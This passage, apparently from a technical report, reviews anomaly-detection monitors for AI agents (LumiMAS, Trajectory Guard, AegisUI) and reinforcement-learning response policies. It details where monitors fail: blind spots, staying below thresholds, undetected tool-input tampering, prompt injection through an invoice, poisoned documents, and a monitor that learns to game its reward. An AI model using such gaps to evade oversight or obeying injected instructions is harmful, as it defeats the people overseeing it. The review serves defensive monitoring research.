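They found that image by searching for it, which shows that such failures exist but not how often the network would miss an ordinary anomaly this way. The problem appeared only with some choices of digits and starting weights, and sometimes it came and went between rounds of training. A company with only normal data cannot tell in advance whether its network will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users search a trained network for such failures before relying on it. A limit on queries per run would also work against the run at (100,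 100). Anyone can make an agent repeat an ordinary action 100 times, whereas an attacker would need to know a good deal about the detector to find an obscure blind spot.

Physicists of the CMS Collaboration encountered this problem when they trained an autoencoder on simulated jets from top quarks and tested it on jets that hypothetical dark-matter particles would produce. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell close to chance as the network learned to copy both kinds of jet. Shrinking the bottleneck from six numbers to as few as two made no difference, so a narrower bottleneck does not reliably solve the problem.

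The remedy penalises the network for accurately copying inputs that do not resemble the training data. During training, a sampling procedure generates inputs that the network currently copies well. The loss is the Wasserstein distance between these inputs and the real training data, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. This restored strong detection across a wide range of simulated signals. Computing the distance took about 90% of the training time, but the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary autoencoder.

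In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) responded more directly to Bouman and Heskes. They rebuilt the digit model, which reached an AUROC of 0.866 when the other digits served as anomalies. They then slightly damaged normal images and trained the network to return the clean version while keeping its output away from the damaged one. With this and several other changes, the AUROC rose to 0.929. More than 40% of the gain came from widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine.

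This training protects only against the kinds of damage it includes. For an AI agent, somebody would have to decide what a slightly wrong run looks like, and small random changes to the number of queries would not prepare the network for a run with 100 queries. The variational version is no safeguard either. In another of Yamaç and colleagues' experiments, a variational autoencoder copied blurred photographs better than sharp ones, so it usually scored the sharp ones as more unusual. Its AUROC for detecting blur was 0.13, where random guessing would give 0.5.

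### Legitimate work that scores high

The unusual run in the table has high readings for data and outside domains. Its error is 3.13 whether the agent was sending supplier records to strangers or downloading statements from a dozen banks for the year-end reconciliation.

Rare work scores high because training minimises the average error across all runs. If one run in 10,000 is a reconciliation with an error of 3.13 and the rest have an error of 0.01, learning to copy the reconciliation would lower the average by at most about 3%. *J-PLUS* (2026), a study of unusual stars, reports a similar effect. The astronomers removed about 8% of their initial sample for quality reasons, and most of the removed objects were binary stars. Since few binaries remained in the training data, the autoencoder became more likely to flag them, even though binary stars are ordinary.

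No single bottleneck setting is right for every agent. A larger network copies rare but legitimate cases better, but *J-PLUS* notes that this also makes such groups harder to detect as anomalies. If a rare group is harmful, the monitor may miss an attack. Yamaç and colleagues describe the same trade-off mathematically: too much capacity lets the network copy anomalies, and too little makes it lose details that only some normal groups have.

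Raising the threshold to 3.2 would stop the alert for the reconciliation, but also for any theft with the same score. A better option would be to give the monitor the reconciliation schedule and check those runs against their own rules. This works for scheduled events, but not for unannounced changes such as a supplier's new billing software.

### What the error on each feature can explain

Because the reconstruction error is an average over features, an investigator can see how much each feature contributes to it. In the unusual run, data read and outside domains contribute 6.25 each, nearly all of the 12.52 total, so the investigator knows to look at what the agent read and which domains it contacted. The sign of each difference also shows its direction. In this run, the agent read more than the copy predicts.

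A large error on a feature does not prove that the feature is at fault. In the example with queries and records, suppose a run makes no queries but returns four records, at (0, 4). The code is 2 and the copy is (2, 2), so both features have a squared error of 4. These equal errors do not show whether the agent obtained records by another route or the log failed to count its queries. At (100, 100) both errors are zero, although both values are extreme. If the input is an embedding, the breakdown by feature is nearly useless, because a clerk cannot interpret a large error on, for example, its 212th number.

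Rules can make alerts easier to understand. *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025), a paper on faults in metro trains, describes earlier systems that learned rules linking the raw sensor readings to the autoencoder's error. It argues that rules predicting the final yes-or-no warning are easier to follow than those. For the invoice agent, such a rule might be "data read above 3 and outside domains above 2". The rule explains why the monitor raised the alert, but the clerk still has to find out why the agent contacted those domains.

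### Isolation forests as an alternative

A company should probably try an isolation forest before it trains a neural network. This method picks a random feature and a random value within that feature's range, then splits the runs at that value. It repeats this until every run is alone, which produces one tree, and it builds many trees this way. Unusual runs tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so the anomaly score depends on the average number of splits needed across the trees.

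An isolation forest would easily flag the run at (100, 100), because almost any random split between 3 and 100 separates it from all the ordinary runs. It may be worse at detecting broken relationships between features, because each split considers only one feature, and a run whose values are all individually ordinary can take several splits to isolate. It also needs a fixed list of numbers for each run, so it cannot take a sequence of tool calls directly as input.

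Neural networks do not reliably beat an isolation forest on tables of numbers. In a comparison on heart-rhythm data reported by Yamaç and colleagues, the isolation forest had an F1 score of 53%, higher than seven of the ten existing neural methods. Their own autoencoder reached 71%, but they used labelled anomalies, which the accounts department does not have, to choose which version of the trained network to keep. For four features per run, an isolation forest with a few fixed limits may well be enough. The case for an autoencoder is stronger for scoring the order and content of an agent's steps.

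## Autoencoders tested on AI agents

Three studies published between August 2025 and March 2026 tested autoencoders as monitors of AI agents. One scored logs of several agents working together, another scored lists of an agent's steps, and the third scored the messages agents use to build screens for users. All three trained their autoencoders only on harmless examples but used harmful ones to tune them, so an accounts department with no recorded fraud could not tune an autoencoder the same way.

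### Logs from several agents

*LumiMAS* monitors applications, such as a trip planner with three agents, in which several agents share a task. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to the language model and every use of a tool. Three autoencoders then score the log.

One of them takes 35 numerical log features for each agent's turn, including how long the turn took, how much text the model read and wrote, how many tool calls failed and how often the agent repeated itself. It is a recurrent network, like the sequence autoencoder for machine sensors, and compresses all the turns into one code (64 numbers for the trip planner).

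A second recurrent autoencoder works on text. It turns each output of the language model into an embedding of 384 numbers, then compresses and rebuilds the sequence of embeddings.

The combined autoencoder joins the codes from the other two end to end and learns to rebuild the joined list. This means it can detect odd pairings, such as ordinary text that took an unusual amount of work to produce. But it never receives the log, so anything the first two encoders leave out of their codes cannot affect its score.

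The researchers simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each of seven applications. They tested each detector on 200 further runs, half of them harmful. In two applications built for the purpose, the model itself caused the harm by inventing answers or relying on stereotypes. In the others, they attacked the agents. They put false information in the user's prompt, forced the model to produce output the agent could not read, or added an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a certain name. They also set up web pages that led an agent from link to link, and poisoned a database of reference documents.

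The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate, for agents running on GPT-4o mini.

| Failure | Log features | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Biased answers | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| False information in the prompt | 90% / 40% | 96% / 23% | 88% / 24% |
| Unreadable output and retries | 100% / 40% | 95% / 23% | 100% / 24% |
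| Instruction triggered by a name | 58% / 40% | 68% / 23% | 64% / 24% |
| Web pages that waste the agent's time | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| Poisoned documents | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

The two attacks that make agents waste time leave obvious marks in a log, and all three detectors did well on them. Poisoned documents change what the agents write more than how they work, so log features were almost useless for detecting them. The autoencoder that used those features flagged 80% of the harmful runs, but also 75% of the harmless ones.

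The combined autoencoder flagged harmless runs slightly more often than harmful ones in the poisoning test. The researchers nevertheless call it the most stable of the three, although in their results the text autoencoder had a higher average accuracy over the seven failures (77% against 75%) and a slightly lower false-positive rate.

One possible cause is that the combined network did not have to compress its input in the poisoning test. Its middle layer held 96 numbers, as many as the input, so it could in principle have copied anything. But this is at most part of the explanation, because the middle layer was even wider than the input in the test with invented answers, where the combined network did best of the three.

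The researchers also tried feeding the log features and the embeddings into a single autoencoder from the start. This raised recall to 82% and cut the false-positive rate to 38% for poisoned documents, but it raised the false-positive rate for invented answers from 12% to 33%.

The results also depended on which language model the agents used. With o3-mini, the combined autoencoder's false-positive rate for invented answers was 38%. The researchers suggest that o3-mini's shorter reasoning leaves less text to analyse. Log features, however, became much better at detecting bias, with a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 15%. A company that changes its agents' model may therefore need a different detector as well as a new baseline.

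Most of these false-positive rates are far too high for the invoice agent. A rate of 24% would mean about 2,400 false alerts a month. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score on a validation set in which half the runs were harmful. A company where one run in 1,000 is harmful would need a much higher threshold, which would catch fewer attacks.

LumiMAS's combined autoencoder took an average of 0.057 seconds to score a log, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method that relied on a language model. Training the three networks takes minutes on a graphics processor and about an hour or two without one. The 0.057 seconds covers only the scoring, though. Some log features, such as an agent's total running time and the length of its final output, are not available until the agent has finished its turn, and by then the invoice agent may have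 drafted the payment.

The researchers also changed the trip planner after training. Rewording one agent's description raised the false-positive rate from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a weather tool raised it to 89%. This was one experiment on one application, but it is another reason to retrain when an agent gets a new tool.

### Sensible steps for the wrong task

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to process an invoice, but the agent plans to look up a customer, reset a password and send a confirmation. These steps make sense together and come in a normal order, so an autoencoder trained on many kinds of task would rebuild them well. Its input doesn't include the request, so its error would be the same whatever the clerk had asked for.

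Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, addresses this by pairing the autoencoder with a second network that reads the task. The task network turns an embedding of the request into a list of 128 numbers, t. A recurrent encoder reads the steps and compresses them into another list of 128 numbers, s, and a decoder rebuilds the steps from s. Training minimises

L = L_contrastive + α · L_reconstruction

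with α set to 0.5. The reconstruction term is the usual squared error. The contrastive term is a triplet margin loss, which for one task and two plans is

L_contrastive = max(0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1)

Here d is the distance between two lists of numbers, s comes from the right plan for the task, and s′ comes from a plan for some other task. If the invoice plan is 0.4 from the invoice task and the password plan is 0.9 from it, the loss is 0.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.5. Training moves the lists until the loss reaches zero, which happens when the password plan is at least 1 further from the task than the invoice plan. A sensible plan for the wrong task can then score as anomalous because it is far from the task, even if the decoder rebuilds it perfectly.

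On a validation set with equal numbers of normal and altered plans, the F1 score was 0.92 with both the reconstruction and contrastive terms, 0.82 with the contrastive term alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone.

The contrastive term may not separate similar tasks well. In training, the wrong plans are the other 15 in the same batch, and most of those probably belong to very different tasks. Learning to tell an invoice from a music playlist prepares the network much less well for telling an honest invoice from a fraudulent one, where the plan still fits the task.

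Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal plans from two public collections. Steps in one collection are short commands for tasks such as banking and telecoms, and steps in the other are structured tool calls. GPT-5 created anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal plans. In one telecoms example, the customer's plan was to add international calling and upgrade a phone, and GPT-5 inserted a search for new applications to download.

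On 1,000 normal plans and 836 altered ones, the model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 94%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the normal plans. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes the method as working without anomaly labels. The network does learn without them, but Advani chose its threshold on a validation set that included GPT-5's alterations, so the threshold is tuned to the same kind of anomaly that makes up the main test.

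An isolation forest had an F1 score of 0.53 on the same data, lower than the 0.63 that flagging every plan would have scored. This is weak evidence against isolation forests in general, because this one received only the average of the embeddings of all the steps. As Advani points out, averaging dilutes the one or two steps that are wrong. A variational autoencoder with averaged embeddings scored only 0.69.

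Two further tests used attacks and failures from other researchers. The model caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test included a normal run, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A detector trained on other data might well flag these runs just because they look unfamiliar. RAS-Eval also contains harmless runs, and *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* used 605 of them in its experiments. Scoring those runs would have shown how much of the 86% was real detection.

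Trajectory Guard takes 0.03 seconds per plan on a graphics processor and 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor. The language-model judges in the same comparison took between 0.56 and 0.89 seconds, though the best of them was slightly more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.95. Trajectory Guard is less accurate on longer plans, which is the usual weakness of a fixed-length code. Its F1 score was 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for plans of 11 or more.

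Trajectory Guard essentially scores plans, because its input is the task and a list of steps for completing it, without the tools' outputs. The attack and failure logs record what agents actually did, but the model still scores only the steps. A company could therefore use it to stop a bad plan before the first action if the agent writes a full plan in advance. Many agents instead choose each step after reading the result of the last one.

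Scoring the plan would help little with the hidden line in the invoice, because the plan is correct and the fraud begins only when the agent reads the attachment. Scoring the finished tool calls instead would still leave out the database's response, which contains the supplier's real account number.

### Messages that build a screen

Some agents now design the screen that a user sees. The agent sends a structured message listing buttons, forms and data sources, and a program on the user's device draws them. The message can pass every format check and still be dangerous. For example, it might include a button labelled "View invoice" that deletes an account.

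In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) compared three detectors for such messages. They had no real messages, so they wrote a program to generate 3,000 harmless ones, for uses such as booking, online shopping and workflow approval, and 1,000 harmful ones. The program made each harmful message by altering a harmless one in one of five ways: adding password fields, connecting a display to confidential data, putting a harmless label on a destructive button, letting an approval go through before the required checks, or overloading the screen with extra components.

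Eighteen numbers represent each message. Some describe its structure, such as the number of components and how deeply they are nested. Others count sensitive words, or buttons that have a harmless label but trigger a risky action. The autoencoder compresses the 18 numbers to 16 and then to 8, and reconstructs them by reversing these steps. It trained on 2,400 harmless messages. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the only detector that learned from labelled attacks. The test set held 200 harmful and 600 harmless messages.

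| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught | False alerts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 3,200 messages, a quarter of them attacks, without labels | 87 | 28 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | 2,400 harmless messages | 147 | 39 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 3,200 messages, a quarter of them attacks, with labels | 148 | 3 | 0.952 |

At these thresholds, the autoencoder caught almost as many attacks as the random forest. Training on labelled data mainly reduced false alerts, from 39 to 3. Uddin and Hajira reasonably conclude that a company with no attack history could start with an autoencoder and switch once it has collected enough labelled incidents. They suggest using the autoencoder only to log alerts at first, because blocking 6.5% of harmless screens would annoy users.

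Unlabelled attacks made up a quarter of the isolation forest's training data, so it learned to treat some of them as normal. A fairer test would have trained it on the same 2,400 harmless messages as the autoencoder. The result is therefore weak evidence that a company should skip the simpler method.

Uddin and Hajira set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on the training data. At that threshold, it should flag about 30 of 600 harmless messages, but it flagged 39. This fits the earlier warning about thresholds based on training errors, although a difference of nine could easily be due to chance.

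They also tried middle layers of different sizes. With four numbers, the network copied harmless messages so badly that the threshold became useless, and with 16 it copied the attacks well too. They chose eight. Ruling out 16 required a set of known attacks, so harmful data influenced the final design even though the network never trained on any.

A more serious problem is that the same two people designed the attacks and the features. Their list of sensitive words includes "ssn" and "secret", and some of their data-leak attacks use names such as "internal.user_ssn". When a leak used a name without a listed word, the random forest tended to miss it. An outside attacker has no reason to use the listed words, so recall would probably be lower in practice.

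Uddin and Hajira break down results by type of attack only for the random forest. It caught every screen with extra components and did worst on mislabelled buttons. Their measure of mislabelling divides the number of mislabelled buttons by the number of components, so one bad button on a screen of 20 components raises it by only 0.05. A rule that blocks any screen with even one mislabelled button would avoid this problem. Uddin and Hajira give no speed figures and did not test attackers who know which features the detector uses.

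### How the designs compare

The designs of the three systems can be compared, but their scores cannot be ranked because the systems were tested on different data and used different definitions of harmful behaviour.

| | LumiMAS | Trajectory Guard | AegisUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A log of several agents | A list of steps | One message |
| Input | 35 features per agent's turn, embeddings of model output | Embeddings of the task and each step | 18 features |
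| Uses the order of events | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Compares steps with the task | No | Yes | No |
| Source of harmful data | Model errors and staged attacks in simulated runs | GPT-5's alterations, published attack and failure logs | A program's alterations |
| Harmful data helped to choose | Threshold | Threshold | Size of the middle layer |

Log features like those in LumiMAS seem best for catching malfunctions in the invoice agent, such as endless retries. Comparing the agent's actions with its task would help detect when it drifts into work that nobody requested. If the agent also built the clerk's approval screen, features like those in AegisUI would be useful there.

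All three autoencoders would probably miss the changed bank account. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes a detector that struggled with similar changes, despite two advantages over these autoencoders. It was trained on labelled attacks and received embeddings of both the tools' inputs and their answers. It caught 87% of attacks that altered both, but only 37% of those that altered the input alone, such as by swapping one file path for another. The 37% figure is based on only 57 runs, but an autoencoder that has never trained on an attack is unlikely to do better from similar embeddings.

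The same study gives reason to doubt how well any of these detectors would work on new kinds of tasks. When the training and test runs shared tasks, a detector that used tool names and response lengths, but not the text, had an AUROC of 0.898. When the test tasks were new, the AUROC fell to 0.640. With embeddings of the text, it fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. None of the three autoencoder studies reports a test on tasks that were absent from the training data.

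No result in the three studies comes from live company traffic. LumiMAS provides the most realistic evidence on false alarms, because real language models carried out its harmless runs, though the researchers set up the tasks. Every harmful example in the main tests of Trajectory Guard and AegisUI is synthetic. The Who&When logs contain agent failures that nobody injected, but they include no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. This weakness is common in the field. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* rated 85 agent security papers on four qualities, and real-world applicability scored lowest, at 2.9 out of 5.

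Some newer monitors learn normal behaviour without an autoencoder. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a finite state machine, which is a map of an agent's states and the actions that connect them. The map can stay small because the agents tested used only 6 to 42 distinct actions. On one benchmark, a single map fitted the runs of four different language models, which suggests that tools and prompts shape an agent's routine more than the model does. The jump in false alarms after LumiMAS's agents received a weather tool is consistent with this. The method also helped flag failing runs of a coding agent before they finished.

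*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a detector that scores each step by how far it departs from successful runs. In one example, the detector flagged a coding error at step 6 but missed the faulty reasoning at step 5 that had caused it, because step 5 scored just below the threshold. For the invoice agent, a one-step delay could mean having to cancel a draft payment instead of stopping the agent before it drafts one.

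## Choosing a response by reinforcement learning

After a monitoring system gives an unusual run an anomaly score, it must still choose a response. The simplest policy takes one action when the score passes a threshold, such as holding the payment whenever the score is above 0.09. Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a program to choose actions whose effects unfold over time, can produce a policy with more actions and finer distinctions. The studies described below tried it on networks, server logs, vehicle software and small devices. None trained or tested a response policy on an AI agent, so they are only indirect evidence of how well such a policy would work there.

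### The decision problem

The state is the information available to the monitor when it chooses a response. For the invoice agent, that could be the anomaly score, the agent's privileges, the sensitivity of the data it is handling and any alerts from the past week. The same score matters more if the agent can release payments than if it can only draft them.

The monitor can allow the run, log it for later review, ask the clerk, slow the agent down, revoke its credentials or isolate it from the network.

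The reward puts a number on the result:

reward = − (harm done) − (cost of the interruption)

The highest possible reward is zero, given for a harmless run that nobody interrupts. Interruptions take up the clerk's time and sometimes lead to a late-payment fee. The penalty for harm is harder to set, particularly when the agent leaks data rather than loses money.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose it costs €10 to hold a draft until the clerk has checked it, and the check prevents a loss of €500 if the payment is fraudulent. If the probability of fraud is p, letting the draft through costs €500 × p on average. Holding it is cheaper when 500p is greater than 10, so we can calculate without reinforcement learning that the monitor should hold every draft with a probability of fraud above 2%.

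The detector in the first section raised 70 alerts a month, of which 8 (11%) were real. Holding all 70 drafts would cost €700 and save €4,000. Lowering the threshold saves money only if more than 2% of the additional alerts are frauds. If it adds 150 alerts and catches one more fraud, the company spends €1,500 to save €500, even though the share of frauds among all alerts, at 4%, is still above 2%.

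The threshold also depends on the amount at stake. For a payment of €27,000, the threshold is 10 divided by 27,000, or 0.04%. About 0.1% of all runs in this example are harmful, which is above that threshold, so the clerk should check every payment of that size, whatever its score.

A second action adds a second threshold. Suppose the clerk spots only 80% of frauds, while revoking the agent's credentials stops all of them but costs €100 in delayed work. The average cost in euros is then 500p for allowing the draft, 10 + 100p for asking the clerk and 100 for revoking the credentials. Asking the clerk is cheapest when p is between 2.5% and 90%, and revoking is cheapest above that.

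All of this requires a probability of harm, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a probability. A company can estimate the probability by reviewing a sample of runs at each level of the score and counting the harmful ones. If it has no recorded fraud, it has to guess. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because calculating the reward requires knowing which runs caused harm.

### When an action changes what happens next

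The calculation above treats each draft as a separate decision. That is reasonable for a run of three calls, but less so for an agent that spends all day on the year-end reconciliation. If the monitor slows that agent down, the monitor can examine several more calls before deciding whether to revoke the agent's credentials. Revoking them at once prevents further harm but also ends the record that might have explained the odd behaviour. If the monitor blocks one tool, the agent may try to reach the same goal with another. The best action at each point therefore depends on what it leads to, and reinforcement learning is designed for such problems.

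Q-learning is one of the standard methods. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward for taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each action, it compares the estimate with what happened and moves it part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

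Suppose the reconciliation agent has a moderately high score. The current estimates are −19 for asking the clerk and −20 for slowing the agent down, so the policy would normally ask the clerk. This time it tries slowing the agent down, as an experiment. The delay costs 4, and the next few calls look ordinary, which leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of −2. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is

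−20 + 0.1 × [ −4 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−20) ] = −18.58

Slowing the agent down now ranks above asking the clerk. A single run has changed the policy, and if the calls only looked ordinary, the change has made the policy worse. Training therefore needs very many runs and a reliable reward.

The estimates fit in a table when there are only a few states. For larger numbers of states, a neural network called a deep Q-network usually calculates them from the features of the state.

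### When the best policy is still a threshold

Even when actions have later effects, the best policy can be very simple. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) showed this for a company network under attack. Every 30 seconds, the defender sees the number of severe alerts, lesser alerts and login attempts. It then either leaves the network open or blocks all outside access, which stops any intrusion but also cuts off customers. This is called an optimal stopping problem because the only decision is when to block access.

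The defender never observes the intrusion directly, so it relies on a belief, which is the probability that an intrusion has begun given everything seen so far. Suppose this belief is 5% for the reconciliation agent, and the agent then contacts an unfamiliar domain. If this happens five times as often in harmful runs as in harmless ones, the belief rises to 21% by Bayes' rule. A second independent sign of the same strength raises it to 57%.

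Hammar and Stadler prove that an optimal policy is to stop when the belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a fixed threshold α*. As the belief rises, the average reward for stopping follows a straight line and the value of continuing follows a curve that bends upwards, so stopping can be better only over one unbroken range of beliefs. Stopping is best when an intrusion is certain, so this range runs from α* to 1.

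The threshold differs from the one-step 2% because it includes the value of waiting for more evidence. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical, so the researchers trained a neural network in simulation, using alert counts measured on an emulated network. Training took about six hours on a graphics processor. The neural network learned a fairly soft threshold and was very likely to block access once total alerts passed 130. Its results were close to those of an ideal defender who knows exactly when the intrusion starts.

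The two rules used for comparison were weak. One always blocked access at the sixth step, which was too early in half of the episodes, and the other blocked access at the first alert, which was too early in 80%. Since the learned policy roughly amounts to a limit on the number of alerts, a fairer comparison would have been with the best fixed limit, which a company could find by trying a few dozen values. Intrusions were also frequent in the simulated network, with one starting after two and a half minutes on average, whereas the invoice agent goes wrong in one run in a thousand.

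*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) extends the result to several responses. The defender can first revoke user certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally close the gateway. The best policy can then be a series of thresholds, lowest for the first response and highest for the last. For the invoice agent, that might mean holding drafts at a fairly low probability of harm and revoking credentials only at a much higher one.

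The result for several responses requires that the defender take its actions in a fixed order and, roughly speaking, that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. The second condition would fail for the silent routers that Adebayo studied, where an unusually quiet record was the sign of trouble. It might also fail for an AI agent that skips its supplier check.

Knowing that the answer is a set of thresholds makes learning much easier. Hammar and Stadler shift all the thresholds in a random direction, then in the opposite one, run a simulated episode for each, and move towards the settings that earned more reward. They report that this beat leading general-purpose algorithms on their network. The abstract of their 2025 version of *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* doesn't mention reinforcement learning. It calls the method "stochastic approximation", which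 is arguably a better description of a search for three threshold values.

A real attacker who learns the threshold can try to stay below it. Neither proof covers this case, because the intruders in both papers follow a fixed script.

### Adjusting thresholds and selecting detectors

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to tune the detector itself. The action then usually has no effect on what the monitored system does next, which removes the main reason for using reinforcement learning.

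Xiong and Cai (2025), in *Improving Log-Based Anomaly Detection through Learned Adaptive Filter*, adjusted the thresholds of two existing detectors for server logs, DeepLog and LogAnomaly. Both detectors predict the next event in a log and raise an alert if the actual event is not among the k most likely ones. A larger k produces fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies. Engineers normally use the same k for all log sequences, but Xiong and Cai trained a policy to choose k for each sequence.

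The idea would suit a company with several kinds of agent. After the invoice agent queries the database, only one next call is normal, so k should be 1. A coding agent may have ten reasonable next commands. Xiong and Cai report significantly better detection than with a fixed k on two public collections of logs, although they note that researchers in this field typically treat an F1 difference of more than 0.01 as significant. The policy's choice of k doesn't affect the next log event, so an ordinary model trained to predict a good k might do as well. Xiong and Cai argue that collecting the training data for such a model would be difficult.

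*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a deep Q-network to select anomaly detectors for the seven backend services of an automated parking system for four small vehicles at the University of Stuttgart. The network receives statistics on each service's processor and memory use and picks one of seven detectors for each service. There are 823,543 possible combinations, so the network scores the choices for each service separately and adds up the scores.

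The policy reached an F1 score of 0.69 on test data, while the best single detector, applied to all services, reached 0.11. A simpler version of the network, which did not explicitly model how the services affect one another, reached 0.47.

The gap between 0.69 and 0.11 is probably weak evidence for choosing among detectors. The policy trained on 300,000 data points labelled as normal or anomalous, while the single detectors had no labels. The policy may also have learned to classify the data itself. Two of the seven detectors hardly ever raised an alert, catching about 1% of anomalies or fewer, and another raised alerts constantly, so the policy could label data as normal by choosing a quiet detector or as anomalous by choosing the noisy one. Weiß and colleagues did not compare the policy with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels, which would have shown whether this was happening.

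Their rewards also imply a cost-based threshold. They gave +40 for a correct alert, −15 for a false one, −20 for a missed anomaly and +0.1 for correctly staying silent. With these numbers, an alert earns more than silence when

40p − 15(1 − p) > −20p + 0.1(1 − p)

which means when the probability p of an anomaly is above about 20%. The researchers say that a missed anomaly costs more than a false alarm, as it does for the invoice agent, but a threshold of 20% would still be ten times too high for a €500 fraud.

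### Filtering traffic and choosing countermeasures

*Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* uses a learned policy to decide which network traffic needs closer examination. The policy receives a summary of five minutes of traffic and chooses between "contain" and "allow". It was trained with rewards based on labels showing whether the traffic was malicious. The policy makes this choice without the autoencoder. The system then multiplies the autoencoder's anomaly score by 1 for "contain" or 0 for "allow", and uses the result to decide what a language model should examine first. Human analysts do any blocking.

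Because of the multiplication, traffic gets a high priority only if the policy chooses "contain" and the anomaly score is high. Traffic that the policy allows gets a priority of zero, however unusual it is. This would be a poor design for the invoice agent, because a policy trained on known attacks is most likely to be wrong about new ones, which the autoencoder is there to detect. A company could avoid this problem by sending the clerk any run with a very high score, whatever the policy chose.

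The researchers compared four reward schemes. On simulated data, the scheme that penalised missed attacks most heavily caught 99.8% of attacks with a precision of 64%. The scheme that penalised false alarms most heavily had a precision of 98% but caught only half of the attacks. On a public dataset, however, the scheme meant to reduce false alarms had the highest recall of the four, at 87%. The researchers conclude that a security team can adapt the policy to its priorities through rewards alone, but the result on the public dataset casts some doubt on that. Chance may have affected this result, because the dataset had only about 12,000 records even before the researchers grouped them into five-minute windows.

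In recorded traffic, containing one window doesn't change the next, so this too is a series of one-step decisions. A classifier that estimates the probability of an attack would offer the same trade-off, and the security team could adjust its threshold without retraining.

*CyberForce* (2023) is different because its actions change the device it monitors. It tested its method on ten small computers that served as radio sensors, using six pieces of malware. When an autoencoder flagged a device's behaviour as abnormal, a deep Q-network chose one of four countermeasures: changing the device's network address, creating decoy files for ransomware to encrypt, disguising file types, or cleaning up the system libraries. Each countermeasure works against only some of the malware.

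The devices trained separately and regularly combined their networks into a shared one. With ten devices, the shared network chose correctly 96% of the time after 400 training episodes per device, while a single learner needed 1,300 episodes to do as well. The paper counts this as saving about two-thirds of the learning time, but the total amount of training rose to about 4,000 episodes across the ten devices. A company with twelve subsidiaries could pool the experience of their invoice agents in the same way, without sharing the invoices.

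### When the detector supplies the reward

After applying a countermeasure, *CyberForce* waits two minutes and has the autoencoder examine the device again. The policy gets a reward of +1 if the behaviour now looks normal and −1 otherwise. Training therefore doesn't need a person to report whether the countermeasure worked, but the reward is wrong whenever the autoencoder misclassifies the behaviour.

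The researchers tested the autoencoder on about 1,000 samples of each situation. It recognised each of the six infections at least 99% of the time before any countermeasure, and almost always recognised a device as normal after the correct one. After a wrong countermeasure, it should still have flagged the device as abnormal, but for four of the six pieces of malware it did so less than 1% of the time.

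The average reward for a countermeasure is the share of samples that the autoencoder classifies as normal minus the share it classifies as abnormal. The table gives the averages calculated from the published accuracies.

| Malware | Correct countermeasure | Wrong countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware_PoC | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Bdvl | +0.99 | −0.19 to +0.05 |
| Beurk | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Jakoritar | +1.00 | +0.99 to +1.00 |
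| The Tick | +0.99 | +1.00 |
| Dataleak | +0.99 | +1.00 |

A policy can learn the right response to the first two from these rewards. For Beurk and Jakoritar, the correct countermeasure earns almost no more than the wrong ones. For The Tick and Dataleak, every wrong countermeasure earns slightly more than the correct one, so a policy that maximises its reward would leave both running. More training would not help, because the policy would only learn the detector's mistakes more precisely.

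The paper nevertheless describes the autoencoder's feedback as precise and reports that the policy chose correctly more than 98% of the time. These claims are hard to reconcile with the accuracies after wrong countermeasures. The training rewards may have come from the samples' known labels instead of the autoencoder's classifications. If so, the 98% is evidence that the network can learn from correct rewards, but not that the automatic rewards are good enough.

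In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers swapped the "normal" and "malware" labels on some devices, and this wrong feedback made the policy less accurate. With two of the three methods for combining the networks, accuracy began to fall once more than half of the devices had swapped labels. With the third, it fell to 60% once more than 30% of the devices had swapped labels.

The same thing could easily happen with an AI agent. Suppose the monitor is rewarded when the anomaly score falls, and it slows down the invoice agent. A slower agent makes fewer calls per minute, so its score may well fall even if it is still paying the fraudster. Isolating the agent could lower the score further, because an idle agent leaves a simple record that an autoencoder may copy almost perfectly. Unless the reward includes a penalty for interrupting work, the policy may learn to isolate the agent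 at every alert.

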